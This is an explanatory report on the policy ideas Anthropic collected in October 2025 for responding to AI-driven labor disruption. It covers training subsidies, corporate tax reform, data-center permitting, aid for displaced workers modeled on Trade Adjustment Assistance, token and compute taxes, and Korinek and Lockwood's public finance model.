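# Anthropic's October 2025 Policy Ideas for AI-Driven Economic Disruption

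## What Anthropic published in October 2025

On 14 October 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a survey of nine kinds of policy that governments might use if AI disrupts work. The ideas range from grants for training workers to new taxes on AI, and most came from outside economists and policy experts. Anthropic grouped them by how badly AI might disrupt the labor market. It wrote that the proposals "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions" and described them as starting points for research and debate. Anthropic's later paper, *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), does state the company's own positions.

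Anthropic published these ideas in response to a change in how people used Claude. By late 2025, its regular publication on this use, the Anthropic Economic Index, showed users handing whole tasks to the model more often and working alongside it less. The company expected this trend to speed up and said it did not know how the change would affect workers.

### The worry behind the ideas

A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. AI companies meter their service in tokens, much as power companies meter electricity in kilowatt-hours. Compute means the chips and data centers that do the calculating, or their capacity. A tax on tokens therefore falls on sales of AI services, while a tax on compute falls on investment in the infrastructure behind them.

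The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* puts it at 50 to 70 percent worldwide and estimates that taxes on labor provide nearly half of government revenue in developed countries.

Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on claims staff and replaces them with an AI service that costs $2 million. If its prices stay the same, $8 million that used to be wages becomes profit for the insurer's owners, and the other $2 million goes to the AI company and its suppliers. The government loses income and payroll tax on $10 million of wages. It gains some tax on profit, but usually less, because owners of capital can defer their income, deduct more from it and move it abroad, as Windfall Trust points out. The government therefore has less money to help the workers when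 they need it. The damage is smaller if the staff soon find work at similar pay, or if competition forces the insurer to pass its savings on to customers.

It is uncertain how far this will go across a whole economy. In *The Smarter State*, Agrawal and Fox expect AI to shift income from labor toward capital, but they think many of the resulting tax questions resemble those that e-commerce and remote work already raised. *Public finance in the age of AI*, a Brookings working paper co-written by the economist Anton Korinek, considers a more extreme case in which machines could do virtually all economically valuable work. Revenue from taxes on labor income would then dwindle, and eventually so would revenue from taxes on human consumption.

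### Where the ideas came from

Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program on 27 June 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, noted that the launch followed dire predictions about job losses from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic (2025) said that the program would pay for research, gather policy proposals and publish more data on how people use AI. Research grants ran up to $50,000. Anthropic also asked for policy briefs of two to three pages and offered the chosen applicants travel, accommodation and an honorarium. It wanted ideas that governments or organizations could adopt within 18 months, but its October document included a national value-added tax, which a government could hardly adopt that quickly.

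The chosen applicants presented in September 2025 at a half-day symposium at Georgetown University in Washington. According to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI’s impacts*, Amodei opened it by asking people to "think urgently" about how to share the wealth that AI creates. Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals* says many of the talks and briefs informed the nine ideas. That fall the company committed $10 million to expanding the program. LSE's *Economic Futures Symposium* describes a second symposium, held in London in November, as the launch of the program's European branch.

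Other ideas came from Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, a panel of outside economists. *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025) counts ten members and quotes one of them, Korinek, who describes the job as guiding research and commenting on Anthropic's assessments of AI's economic effects. Anthropic's October document cites four council members, all of whom Verdict lists as founding members: Korinek, Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania and John Horton of MIT.

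Anthropic labels each of them as a member but does not mention pay. According to an editor's note on *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek's seat is unpaid and Anthropic had no input into the paper. His tie to Anthropic is a poor reason to discount his proposal, since the company acknowledges that a tax on tokens or compute would cost it money. Cowen's contribution is a one-line endorsement of faster permits, which Anthropic wants. Anthropic's choice of speakers, and of which of their ideas to include, probably matters more than any single tie. Neither a universal basic income nor any limit on the pace of AI deployment is among the nine.

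### Three scenarios and nine ideas

Anthropic groups the ideas because it thinks the right response depends on the "rate, scale, and form" of AI's effects. Some measures have advocates who would want them regardless of AI's effects, so a government that adopts them early has little to regret if the disruption turns out mild. Others have drawbacks that only serious harm would justify. A tax on automation, for example, discourages firms from using a helpful technology, but it becomes easier to defend once automation causes workers large losses that the automating firms do not bear.

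| Scenario | Idea | Proposer | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all, including mild ones | 1. Grants to employers that train workers on the job | Abigail Ball and Oren Cass, American Compass | Workers need skills for new kinds of jobs |
| | 2. Tax breaks for retraining and keeping staff | Revana Sharfuddin, Mercatus Center | The tax code favors spending on machines over spending on people |
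| | 3. Closing corporate tax loopholes | David Gamage, University of Missouri | Business profits escape tax while budgets come under strain |
| | 4. Faster permits for data centers and power | Anthropic, with Cowen's support | Approvals hold up construction for years |
| Moderate: measurable wage declines and job losses | 5. Adjustment assistance, on the model of US aid to workers who lost jobs to trade | Marinescu; Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning | Displaced workers need income and new skills |
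| | 6. Taxes on tokens or compute | Korinek and Lee Lockwood, University of Virginia | Revenue from taxes on labor shrinks |
| Fast: dramatic job losses, worsening inequality | 7. Sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI | Several; for Britain, Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy | A few owners capture AI's returns |
| | 8. New or modernized value-added taxes | No single proposer; Horton speaks in favor | Governments rely on income tax while the labor share falls |
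| | 9. New revenue structures, such as a low-rate business wealth tax | Gamage | Highly profitable firms can avoid any single tax |

Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for moving from one scenario to the next. The moderate scenario involves losses for "large portions of the workforce" and the fast one "dramatic" losses, but neither specifies an unemployment rate, wage figure or labor share. Two officials could read the same jobs report and disagree about which list of policies applies. They would also have to agree on how many of the losses were due to AI and how many to an ordinary recession. Mittal and Manning come closest to addressing this with an assistance program that would start at about $700 million a year and have built-in mechanisms to expand or shrink it as displacement changes.

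The grouping also depends on more than severity. A value-added tax counts as a drastic measure only in the United States. The other 37 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, already have one, and they adopted it without any AI emergency. Gamage warns in the same document that governments that wait "will face resource constraints when flexibility is most needed", which is an argument for passing tax reforms before anyone knows which scenario has arrived.

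### Faster permits for data centers and power

Permitting is the one idea of the nine that Anthropic was already advocating. Anthropic says so, and here the prose drops its "some economists propose" manner and becomes a case for action. The company describes three overlapping bottlenecks in the United States:

- Land-use and environmental permits, which a developer may need from federal, state and local authorities.
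- State reviews of transmission projects, which can stretch the building of a new power line to 10 years or more.
- Approval to connect to the electric grid, which typically takes 4 to 6 years for a new power plant.

Anthropic's proposed remedies are mostly federal. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of many projects before they go ahead. Anthropic suggests that agencies analyze whole classes of facilities, such as data centers, in advance so that each later project needs a shorter review. It also wants the federal government to use its existing powers to speed up critical transmission lines, and it wants developers and utilities to work together to find sites that can be connected quickly. Anthropic says these changes would bring investment, growth and jobs to the places where construction happens. It also argues, on security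 grounds, that delay could push vital AI infrastructure offshore.

Faster permitting is an odd item in a list of responses to disruption. The other eight ideas help workers or raise and share out money, while faster permits speed up the technology expected to cause the disruption and could make the harsher scenarios arrive sooner. Anthropic does not discuss that possibility. It treats more infrastructure as a source of productivity and jobs, which may well be right for the economy as a whole and still do little for an insurance clerk who loses work to AI.

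Anthropic names local land-use approvals as one cause of delay, but none of its proposed remedies would change how towns or counties decide on them.

### David Gamage's tax reforms

Gamage supplied two of the nine ideas, more than any other contributor. He is a professor of tax law who worked at the US Treasury from 2010 to 2012, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (Gamage, 2025) also lists work on the design of several state and federal wealth tax bills. He was arguing for stronger state taxes well before AI became a reason for them. Shanske, Avi-Yonah and Gamage (2020) wrote *Reforming State Corporate Income Taxes Can Yield Billions* when, in their view, states needed hundreds of billions of dollars in federal aid. In *Winter Is Coming*, Gamage and Shanske (2025) told states to prepare for federal cuts to Medicaid, weaker tax enforcement and damage from tariffs. AI is one more reason for changes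 he already supported on other grounds, which fits Anthropic's decision to place the loophole reforms among ideas for nearly any scenario.

**The partnership gap.** An ordinary American corporation pays a flat 21 percent federal tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on dividends. A partnership pays no such tax, because its profit passes through to the partners, who report it on their own returns. Equitable Growth's *Tax avoidance among large complex partnerships in the United States* (2025) dates the boom in one popular form, the limited liability company, to the 1990s, after personal tax rates had fallen and a 1996 rule had made pass-through treatment easy to choose. Some of these businesses are now very large. The Multistate Tax Commission (2024), a body of state tax agencies, writes that the Internal Revenue Service has been unable to audit large partnerships, and that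 states which follow the federal system depend on it to do so. Gamage would tax large businesses directly, whatever their legal form.

The traditional defense of pass-through treatment is that it is fair, because each owner pays at a personal rate and a rich partner therefore pays more than a modest one. The Tax Policy Center's *The Case for Corporate Tax* replies that this matters less as the business tax comes to resemble a tax on cash flow. A company that immediately deducts the full cost of a $100 machine saves $21 in tax. The government has in effect bought 21 percent of the machine, and it later collects 21 percent of what the machine earns. On an investment that earns only a normal return, the two amounts cancel out over time. The tax therefore falls only on profit above that return, which economists call rent, and a high flat rate on rent does not discourage investment. Governments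 can pursue progressivity through other taxes. This reply is sound if companies can deduct investments immediately, but weaker otherwise.

The details of such a tax are harder to settle than the principle. The Hamilton Project (2026) published a plan to tax partnerships and similar firms as corporations once their gross receipts pass $25 million, and criticized earlier proposals for giving little detail. Lawmakers would have to define receipts and decide which entities to include. They would also need a rule for businesses with common owners, or a partnership with $60 million in receipts could split into three and fall below the threshold.

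**Taxing profit where the customers are.** Gamage's next reform has two parts. Under market-based apportionment, a state taxes a share of a company's profit equal to the share of its sales made to customers in that state. Under worldwide combined reporting, which is the disputed part, the company must first add up the profit of all its subsidiaries, including foreign ones, and the state applies its share to that total. Frieden and Angus (2021) note that customer-based rules have been part of state corporate taxes for years, in many cases decades.

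A hypothetical software group earns $1 billion in profit worldwide. It makes half its sales in the United States, and one state accounts for 4 percent of its worldwide sales. The group has moved its patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven, and royalties paid to that subsidiary reduce its American profit to $400 million. Most states now allow "water's-edge" reporting, which leaves out foreign subsidiaries. Under this method, the state taxes 8 percent of $400 million, or $32 million, because it accounts for 8 percent of the group's American sales. Under worldwide reporting, the royalties cancel out as payments within the group, and the state taxes 4 percent of $1 billion, or $40 million. Anthropic suggests that AI could make such arrangements more common because software and other intangible assets are easy to move on paper.

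The worldwide method can also leave a state with less to tax. If the group had booked $600 million of profit in the United States, the water's-edge method would have given the state $48 million to tax, while the worldwide method would still have given it $40 million. A state gains from the worldwide method only if companies book a smaller share of their profit than of their sales in the United States.

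Opponents of worldwide combined reporting say that states have tried it and given it up. Lindholm and Wethekam, in *Mandatory Worldwide Combined Reporting*, a paper from the business group COST, call it elegant in theory but harmful in practice. Walczak, in *Leave Worldwide Combined Reporting in the ‘80s, Where It Belongs*, thinks the states that dropped it had good reason. Foreign governments also disliked it. In a 1987 notice, the British Treasury held off acting against the practice "for the present" but kept the power to do so. The notice is in the papers of a 2026 California hearing at which Shanske, Gamage's frequent co-author, testified (*Peering over the Water’s Edge*, 2026). A COST lawyer has warned of an "international tax war" if states bring the practice back.

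ITEP, a research group that favors the reform, asks why a business lobby would so fear a change that the lobby says might lower state revenue. ITEP's *A Revenue Analysis of Worldwide Combined Reporting in the States* (2025) estimates that the reform would instead raise revenue by $18.7 billion a year, or 14 percent. Shanske gave feedback on that report, so it is not fully independent of Gamage's circle. The retaliation argument is stronger, because Britain once prepared to retaliate. Some legislators are willing to take the risk. The accounting firm Eide Bailly noted that A.B. 1790, a California bill to require worldwide reporting, passed its first committee by 4 votes to 2 on 27 April 2026.

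**A business wealth tax.** Gamage's last proposal, which Anthropic reserves for the fast scenario, is a low annual tax on what a business is worth, on top of the tax on what it earns. Having both makes avoidance harder. "Income taxes face accounting manipulation; wealth taxes face asset valuation challenges", he writes, so a company that avoids one will tend to owe the other. Anthropic gives no rate, but at 0.1 percent, for example, a company worth $10 billion would owe $10 million even in a year when its accountants had reduced its reported profit to zero. Gamage compares the wealth tax to an investment manager's management fee, because it pays for the legal system that protects the capital, and the income tax to the performance fee.

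The Cato Institute stresses that a wealth tax is due whether or not the assets produce any income. A young AI company with a high valuation and no profit would owe it every year. Gamage's analogy to a management fee partly answers this, because clients pay the fee in bad years too, but it does not explain where the company would find the cash. The IMF objects that taxing actual returns generally distorts less and is fairer. A 1 percent wealth tax takes a quarter of the return on an asset that yields 4 percent but only a twentieth of the return on one that yields 20 percent, so it is hardest on ordinary investments and lightest on the exceptional profits that worry people about AI. A very low rate reduces this problem but also raises less revenue. The IMF would rather governments repair their taxes on capital income and close the loopholes, whereas Gamage assumes that some loopholes will always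 survive.

Valuation is the other difficulty, and Gamage has worked on a solution. The Roosevelt Institute's *How to Tax the Ultrarich* (2026) draws on a 2023 article he co-wrote about a method called ULTRA. For assets that are hard to price, the government takes a claim on part of the asset instead of cash and collects when the owner sells, so nobody has to estimate the value before then. He and his co-authors devised it for very rich individuals. The method would be less necessary for taxing companies with a quoted share price than for taxing private ones, whose owners may not sell for decades.

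## Evidence from past programs: training subsidies and aid to displaced workers

Three of Anthropic's nine ideas have close precedents. Most American states already pay firms to train their workers, and federal tax law has long had rules on deducting training costs. For six decades the federal government ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Research on these programs shows how employers, workers and officials behave when such help is available, though none of it covers people displaced by AI.

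### Paying employers to train workers

The Workforce Training Grant would pay a private employer about $10,000 a year for each trainee. American Compass suggests defining a trainee as someone who works at least 15 hours a week and spends at least 15 more in a certified training program. The employer could run the program itself, share one with other firms or a union, or pay a community college to teach it. The grant would cover a wage of $13 an hour for the 15 hours of work, and the employer would pay for the training. Highly paid workers would not qualify. The training would also have to fit the job, so a convenience store could not claim the grant for a cashier who is studying nursing.

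A million trainees would cost $10 billion a year. The money would come out of government subsidies for higher education. In *The Workforce-Training Grant*, his original version of the plan for the Manhattan Institute, Cass (2019) put those subsidies at more than $150 billion a year, of which the grant would take about 7 percent. American Compass now puts them at more than $200 billion and would move half of that money to the grant over ten years, eventually enough for ten million trainees.

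The grant would move money from colleges to employers, so it has to do more good than the teaching it replaces. American Compass points out that 41 percent of recent graduates hold jobs that do not require a degree. That is a reason to doubt that more college would help everyone, but it does not show that the same $10,000 would do more good if it went to an employer instead of a college.

The case for going through employers rests partly on the poor record of public training programs. In a Labor Department experiment that American Compass describes, officials randomly offered some job seekers training on top of career advice. Over the next two and a half years, the offer brought no measurable gain in earnings, and fewer than half of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. Employers should have a better idea of which skills they need. But they have reason to hold back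 on teaching widely useful skills, because a rival that paid nothing for the training may hire the worker away. The economist Gary Becker analyzed this problem in the 1960s.

*Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether public money overcomes that reluctance. The study collected records of training grants to firms in 18 states and paired each recipient with a firm in the same industry that had no grant but had similar trends in employment and job advertising over the previous five years. Five years after a first grant, recipients employed about 12.4 percent more people than the comparison implied they would have without it. For the average recipient, with 186 workers, that meant 23 extra jobs.

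The average firm received about $150,000 over those five years and usually had to match it, so each extra job cost roughly $13,000 in combined public and private money. That would be a bargain if the new workers had been unemployed, but Dillon and colleagues could not tell whether they had been or had moved from other employers. Average pay per worker did not change measurably, though that average includes both the people who received training and later recruits, many of them in less skilled jobs.

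Dillon and colleagues argue that the grants paid for at least some training that firms would not otherwise have done. They reason that a grant for training already in the budget is extra cash and should not change whom a firm hires, but hiring did change. Employment also grew about twice as much in places where many employers compete for workers (13 percent against 6), which is where Becker's theory predicts firms will be most reluctant to train. This evidence is good but indirect, because nobody measured how much training the comparison firms did. Firms that apply for grants may also have plans to expand that don't show in their past hiring.

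The result may not carry over to a much larger grant. The median state grant was $1,000 per trainee, a tenth of what American Compass proposes. Firms typically paid half the cost of the training and faced enough paperwork that few would have applied without a real use for the money. A grant that covers a trainee's whole wage gives many more employers a reason to relabel ordinary entry-level work as training. The requirement of 15 hours a week of formal instruction offers some protection, since few entry-level jobs include that much. American Compass would accept some misuse at the start and rely on published data about trainees' later jobs and wages to expose bad programs.

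The state grants went mostly to established firms that were training people they already employed or had just hired. An insurer that has replaced its claims department with software has no reason to apply for money to train claims staff, so any help for the displaced staff would have to come from their next employer. One encouraging result for workers who stay is that firms that trained people for production work, often in efficient manufacturing or computing, later advertised more jobs of the same kind, with higher skill requirements. Dillon and colleagues suggest that such training may have prepared staff to work alongside automation. Their employment data end in 2022, before most firms had used generative AI.

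### Whether the tax code favors machines

Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, argues that American tax law makes it easier to buy a machine than to train the person who will use it. Since July 2025, companies have again been able to deduct the full price of a robot or an AI server in the year they buy it. Training is deductible only if it maintains or improves skills for the employee's present work and does not qualify the employee for a new trade or supply the minimum education the present job requires. A company's education program can give each employee only $5,250 a year tax-free. The program may not favor highly paid staff, and no more than 5 percent of its benefits may go to people who own more than 5 percent of the firm. Sharfuddin would repeal all these limits and let firms deduct any genuine job-related training immediately.

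Congress set the $5,250 cap in 1986. Sharfuddin calculates that it would now be about $15,500 if it had kept up with prices. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the July 2025 law that also restored the write-off for machines, ties the cap to inflation for tax years after 2026 but does not restore the value it has lost since 1986.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel rejects the general claim that the tax code undertaxes capital, though he does not discuss Sharfuddin's proposal. He points out that companies deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so writing off equipment immediately treats it the same way and does not subsidize it. At the 21 percent corporate rate, spending $10,000 on either a salary or a server cuts that year's tax bill by $2,100. Sharfuddin also writes that the code tilted against equipment before July 2025.

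Michel accepts only one large difference, the employer's payroll tax, which a firm owes on wages but not on machines. Like most economists, he thinks workers bear this tax through lower pay, which would mean it does not make them more expensive to employ. That is less true where a minimum wage or a union contract stops pay from falling.

Much of the cost of on-the-job training is pay for the trainee and the instructor, which firms already deduct. Michel's reply therefore shows that most of the supposed bias does not exist, but it does not address training for a different occupation, which many displaced workers would need. York writes in *Expensing Provisions Should Not Favor Physical Over Human Capital* that employers generally cannot deduct education that would qualify a worker for a new type of work. In practice, an employer can usually keep the deduction by counting the payment as extra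 wages, but then the worker owes tax on it.

Suppose the insurer pays $12,000 for a claims clerk to retrain as a data analyst. The first $5,250 can be tax free, and the other $6,750 counts as wages. At a 12 percent income tax rate, plus payroll tax, the clerk owes about $1,300 despite receiving no cash. If the course had only improved the clerk's skills at handling claims, the whole $12,000 could have been tax free. Self-employed people are worse off, because they have no employer to pay them extra wages and cannot deduct a course that leads to a new trade. The ownership rule also bars them from the tax-free $5,250. By Sharfuddin's count, 29.8 million of the country's 35.7 million businesses have no employees.

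So part of her case holds, but how much extra training the reform would produce is uncertain. Sharfuddin cites a study by Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek of an extra deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Training was 15 to 20 percent more common among workers just over 40, but she acknowledges that this was largely due to timing and substitution. For example, an employer could wait a few months to send a 39-year-old on a course. She also expects the reform mainly to change when the government collects revenue, as with equipment write-offs. This seems wrong for the $5,250 cap, because a company that writes off a machine early gives up deductions in later years, whereas a worker who receives a tax-free course never pays tax on it.

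### Trade Adjustment Assistance as a model

Mittal and Manning's program for workers displaced by AI, Automation Adjustment Assistance, would start with a budget like TAA's, about $700 million a year. Manning had sketched the idea some months before Anthropic's document in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (2025), which asked the federal government to explore aid for workers in high-risk occupations. That aid could grow as data on automation and job changes came in. The Federation of American Scientists mentions an earlier attempt to widen TAA in this direction, the TAA for Automation Act of 2019.

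In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, Leibenluft (2026) describes the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as mostly one of neglect. Unions came to call the program "burial insurance". Congress created it in 1962 to make it easier to lower tariffs, but for more than six years officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration and Congress then tightened the rules again, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the following two years. Workers in service industries could not qualify until 2009.

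Congress let TAA's authority to accept new workers lapse in 2022. When Leibenluft wrote in March 2026, the program served only people it had already approved, and the Trump administration had proposed closing it. A program for workers displaced by AI therefore could not be added to a working one and would need a new law.

### Whether the assistance worked

The best-known evaluation of TAA had unfavorable results. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance. By the fourth year, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings. But they had spent so long in training and out of work that their total income over the period was lower, even including the program's payments. The U.S. Department of Labor calculated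 that to have a net gain, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. Leibenluft quotes an estimated net loss to society as a whole of $53,802 per participant.

Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used a different method and found a much more favorable result. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so workers from the same industry could have different chances of getting aid depending on who reviewed their petition. Hyman used these differences, together with census records on about 300,000 workers over 20 years, to estimate the aid's effect. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers without the aid.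 A third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work.

The studies probably disagree mainly because of their comparison groups. People who sign up for two years of retraining may have worse prospects than those who do not, in ways that surveys miss and matching therefore cannot correct. Hyman's method avoids this problem, but his estimate applies to borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator mattered, and may not apply to clear-cut ones. Schochet and colleagues also followed workers for only four years, which is long enough to capture the cost of training but not all of the benefit. Their participants had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished training during a deep recession, while the comparison workers had looked for jobs before it.

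The two studies are closer on value for money than they first appear. Hyman estimates that TAA returned between 0 and 9.1 percent a year on its cost, with 0 meaning it only broke even, and considers this range a lower bound. The yearly gains disappeared by the tenth year, which Hyman attributes to skills going out of date. They faded only in states where training was short, which favors longer courses, but AI might make new skills obsolete faster than trade did. In the places with the highest unemployment, the aid made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labor market. Such moves help when some industries and places are still hiring, but AI could affect office work almost everywhere at once, whereas imports hit particular factory towns.

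Wage insurance has the most promising results. From 2009, TAA offered workers over 50 an alternative to retraining. If they took a new job at lower pay, the program covered half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A worker who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above the age limit with those just below it. According to Leibenluft, they found that wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent over the first two years, and total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The program paid for itself, because people who returned to work sooner paid more tax and drew fewer benefits.

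Anthropic later supported wage insurance. The evidence for it covers only workers of about 50 who had lost their jobs to trade. Younger workers might do better with training because they have more years left to benefit from new skills. Wage insurance also works only if people can find another job, so it is better suited to AI pushing people into worse-paid work than to AI leaving them without work.

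### Who would qualify

A program can help its participants and still not help most of the people it is meant for. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million U.S. jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Workers had to petition and prove that trade had caused their job losses, and many waited months or years for services. Others qualified but could not find a course that seemed worth their time. Leibenluft concludes that officials put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones.

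Denying aid may also have had political consequences. Yotam Margalit, whose work Leibenluft summarizes, found that the incumbent party lost more votes in the 2004 election from job losses to foreign competition than from other job losses. The effect was stronger where more applicants had been denied aid. Manning argues that continued progress in AI depends on public support, and a program that promises help and then withholds it would be unlikely to win that support.

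Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder than proving that trade did. Imports leave records, and an investigator for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could check whether a factory's sales had fallen as imports rose. Even with those records, the legal standard mattered a great deal. Under the 1962 law, imports had to be the major cause of the job losses. According to the Cato Institute, the 1974 law required only that they be an important cause, and from 1981 they had to be at least as important as any other. If an insurer cut 100 claims jobs in a year when it bought AI software, lost customers and moved some work abroad, an investigator would have to decide how many of those cuts the software explained. A rival insurer with no AI might also cut staff because it could not match the first company's prices, and a third might stop hiring rather than lay anyone off.

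Officials could ask employers whether AI caused a layoff. OnLabor reports that New York now requires companies to disclose when automation by AI causes a mass layoff. But an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or may not mention AI to avoid bad publicity. If attributing layoffs to AI brought aid for the staff, employers would have another reason to do it. The Century Foundation has proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of affected occupations and combine it with information about each layoff. Leibenluft goes further and would let people in high-risk occupations or industries qualify automatically. This would be much faster, but it would also help some workers whose jobs disappeared for other reasons.

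The other option is to help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. President Nixon proposed in 1973 to phase out TAA in favor of better unemployment benefits for everyone, and Leibenluft thinks most help for people displaced by AI should likewise be open to all displaced workers. Otherwise, a well-paid analyst who loses a job to AI could receive far more than a cleaner laid off the same week for another reason. The argument is strong, and the difficulty of proving causes makes it stronger, but aid for all displaced workers would cost far more than $700 million a year.

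That budget is small even for a program limited to AI. If 60,000 people lost their jobs to AI each year, $700 million would provide nearly $12,000 for each of them. Hyman puts the average TAA benefit at $25,000 a year for two years, including training and income support. At that rate, the budget would cover 14,000 people, fewer than a quarter of the 60,000. If a million people were laid off each year, the budget would provide $700 each, and paying them all the full benefit would cost $50 billion.

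Congress once planned the kind of aid Mittal and Manning propose, which would grow with need. The Trade Act of 1974 set up a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation.

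## Economic theory and projections: taxes on AI and consumption, and public funds

Aid for large numbers of displaced workers would need new revenue. Three of Anthropic's ideas are possible sources: taxes on AI, taxes on consumption and public investment funds. Much of the theory behind them comes from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. They presented it at a workshop in September 2025, a few weeks before Anthropic published its document, and released the full paper, *Public finance in the age of AI*, in January 2026.

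Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do more and more of the production, but people are still the consumers. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of what the economy produces, for instance by building data centers and power plants for their own purposes, and a tax on human consumption does not cover that share. They do not treat either stage as certain, and they note that demand for some human work may persist even if machines become very capable.

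### How far taxes on labor could fall

Their model of the first stage is a standard one. Capital and labor together produce the economy's output. Owners of capital receive a share α of it, and workers receive the rest, 1 − α. When the government raises the tax on wages, people work less, and the number ε measures how strongly they respond. If ε is 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5 percent. The most that a tax on labor can raise, as a share of output, is then:

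(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The numerator is the workers' share, since a tax on wages cannot take more than workers earn. The denominator accounts for the work people stop doing because of the tax.

With ε at 0.5 and capital's share at one-third, roughly today's level, labor taxes can raise at most 50 percent of output. That ceiling drops to 33 percent if capital's share rises to 0.6, and to just under 10 percent at 0.9. Reaching these ceilings would take tax rates of 75, 83 and 95 percent, so real governments would collect much less. All US taxes together now raise about 25 percent of output. On these assumptions, no tax rate on labor alone could raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29 percent.

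If the economy grew more than fivefold while capital's share rose from one-third to nine-tenths, the ceiling would fall as a share of output but rise in dollars. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labor earnings could rise in such a boom, but they still expect a government that cares about inequality to look for other revenue.

They would replace the lost revenue mainly with a tax on consumption. By their rough estimate, the rate would have to be about 37.5 percent to raise as much as all American taxes do now, because households consume about two-thirds of national income. The rate applies to the price before tax, so a $100 purchase would cost $137.50, and the tax would be about 27 percent of what the buyer paid.

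A constant consumption tax at that rate has the same effect as a 27 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 27 percent levy on existing wealth. It raises the cost of this year's and next year's purchases by the same proportion, so it doesn't discourage saving. An annual tax on ordinary investment income does, which is why consumption taxes do better in the model. The tax reaches owners of capital through the implicit levy on existing wealth. That levy would also fall on retirees who paid income tax on their wages and would be taxed again when they spend their savings.

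The conclusion depends on the government's ability to collect the tax. If evasion or black markets limit the rate, the best policy in the model also includes some tax on the normal return to capital.

### Who pays a token tax and who pays a compute tax

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, would apply a token tax only to final use, as Korinek and Lockwood would. Suppose a household pays $240 a year for a chatbot and a shoe retailer pays $1 million for AI that answers its customers. Under a 10 percent tax, the household owes $24 and the retailer owes nothing.

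A 10 percent VAT would also cost the household $24. The retailer would pay $100,000 of VAT on its AI service, claim it back as a credit, and charge its customers 10 percent on their shoes. A token tax on final use is therefore much like a VAT that covers a single product. But if AI makes the retailer more profitable, the VAT still collects money when people buy the shoes, while the token tax does not cover that part of AI's contribution. A token tax that exempts businesses will raise little if businesses buy most AI services.

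Without the exemption, the retailer would owe $100,000 that it could not reclaim. It would probably raise its prices to recover some of this, and any sales tax would then apply to the higher prices. The retailer might also avoid a better way of answering customers just because of the tax. Korinek and Lockwood rely here on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should generally tax what people consume and avoid taxes that influence how firms choose to produce.

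A compute tax applies at an earlier point. If the AI company spends $1 billion on chips, a 10 percent tax costs it $100 million before it has sold any tokens, and some data centers are no longer worth building. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

Collecting a token tax would be harder than the example suggests. Irwin and colleagues point out that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. This affects a tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill less than a fixed charge per token. Only the company that runs a model can see how many tokens it generated, so Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the count. Customers who run a model on their own machines receive no bill to tax, a problem they leave for further research. A freelancer who uses one subscription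 for both work and private life would also have to divide it between the two. However, governments would collect the tax where customers are, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

### When AI systems absorb the resources

For the second stage, *Public finance in the age of AI* models a deliberately extreme case in which one AI entity owns all the capital. The AI spends part of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest, and people live entirely on the tax the government collects from it. Taxing more this year leaves less capital to grow, just as cutting more wood in a forest leaves fewer trees to grow.

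In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists usually put at around 4 percent a year. The more patient people are, the lower the tax should be. The rate applies to the capital and its yield together, so it takes much more than a 4 percent tax on profit would. If the capital left after the AI's own spending grew from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year, the government would take $4.8 trillion, or 24 percent of the gain.

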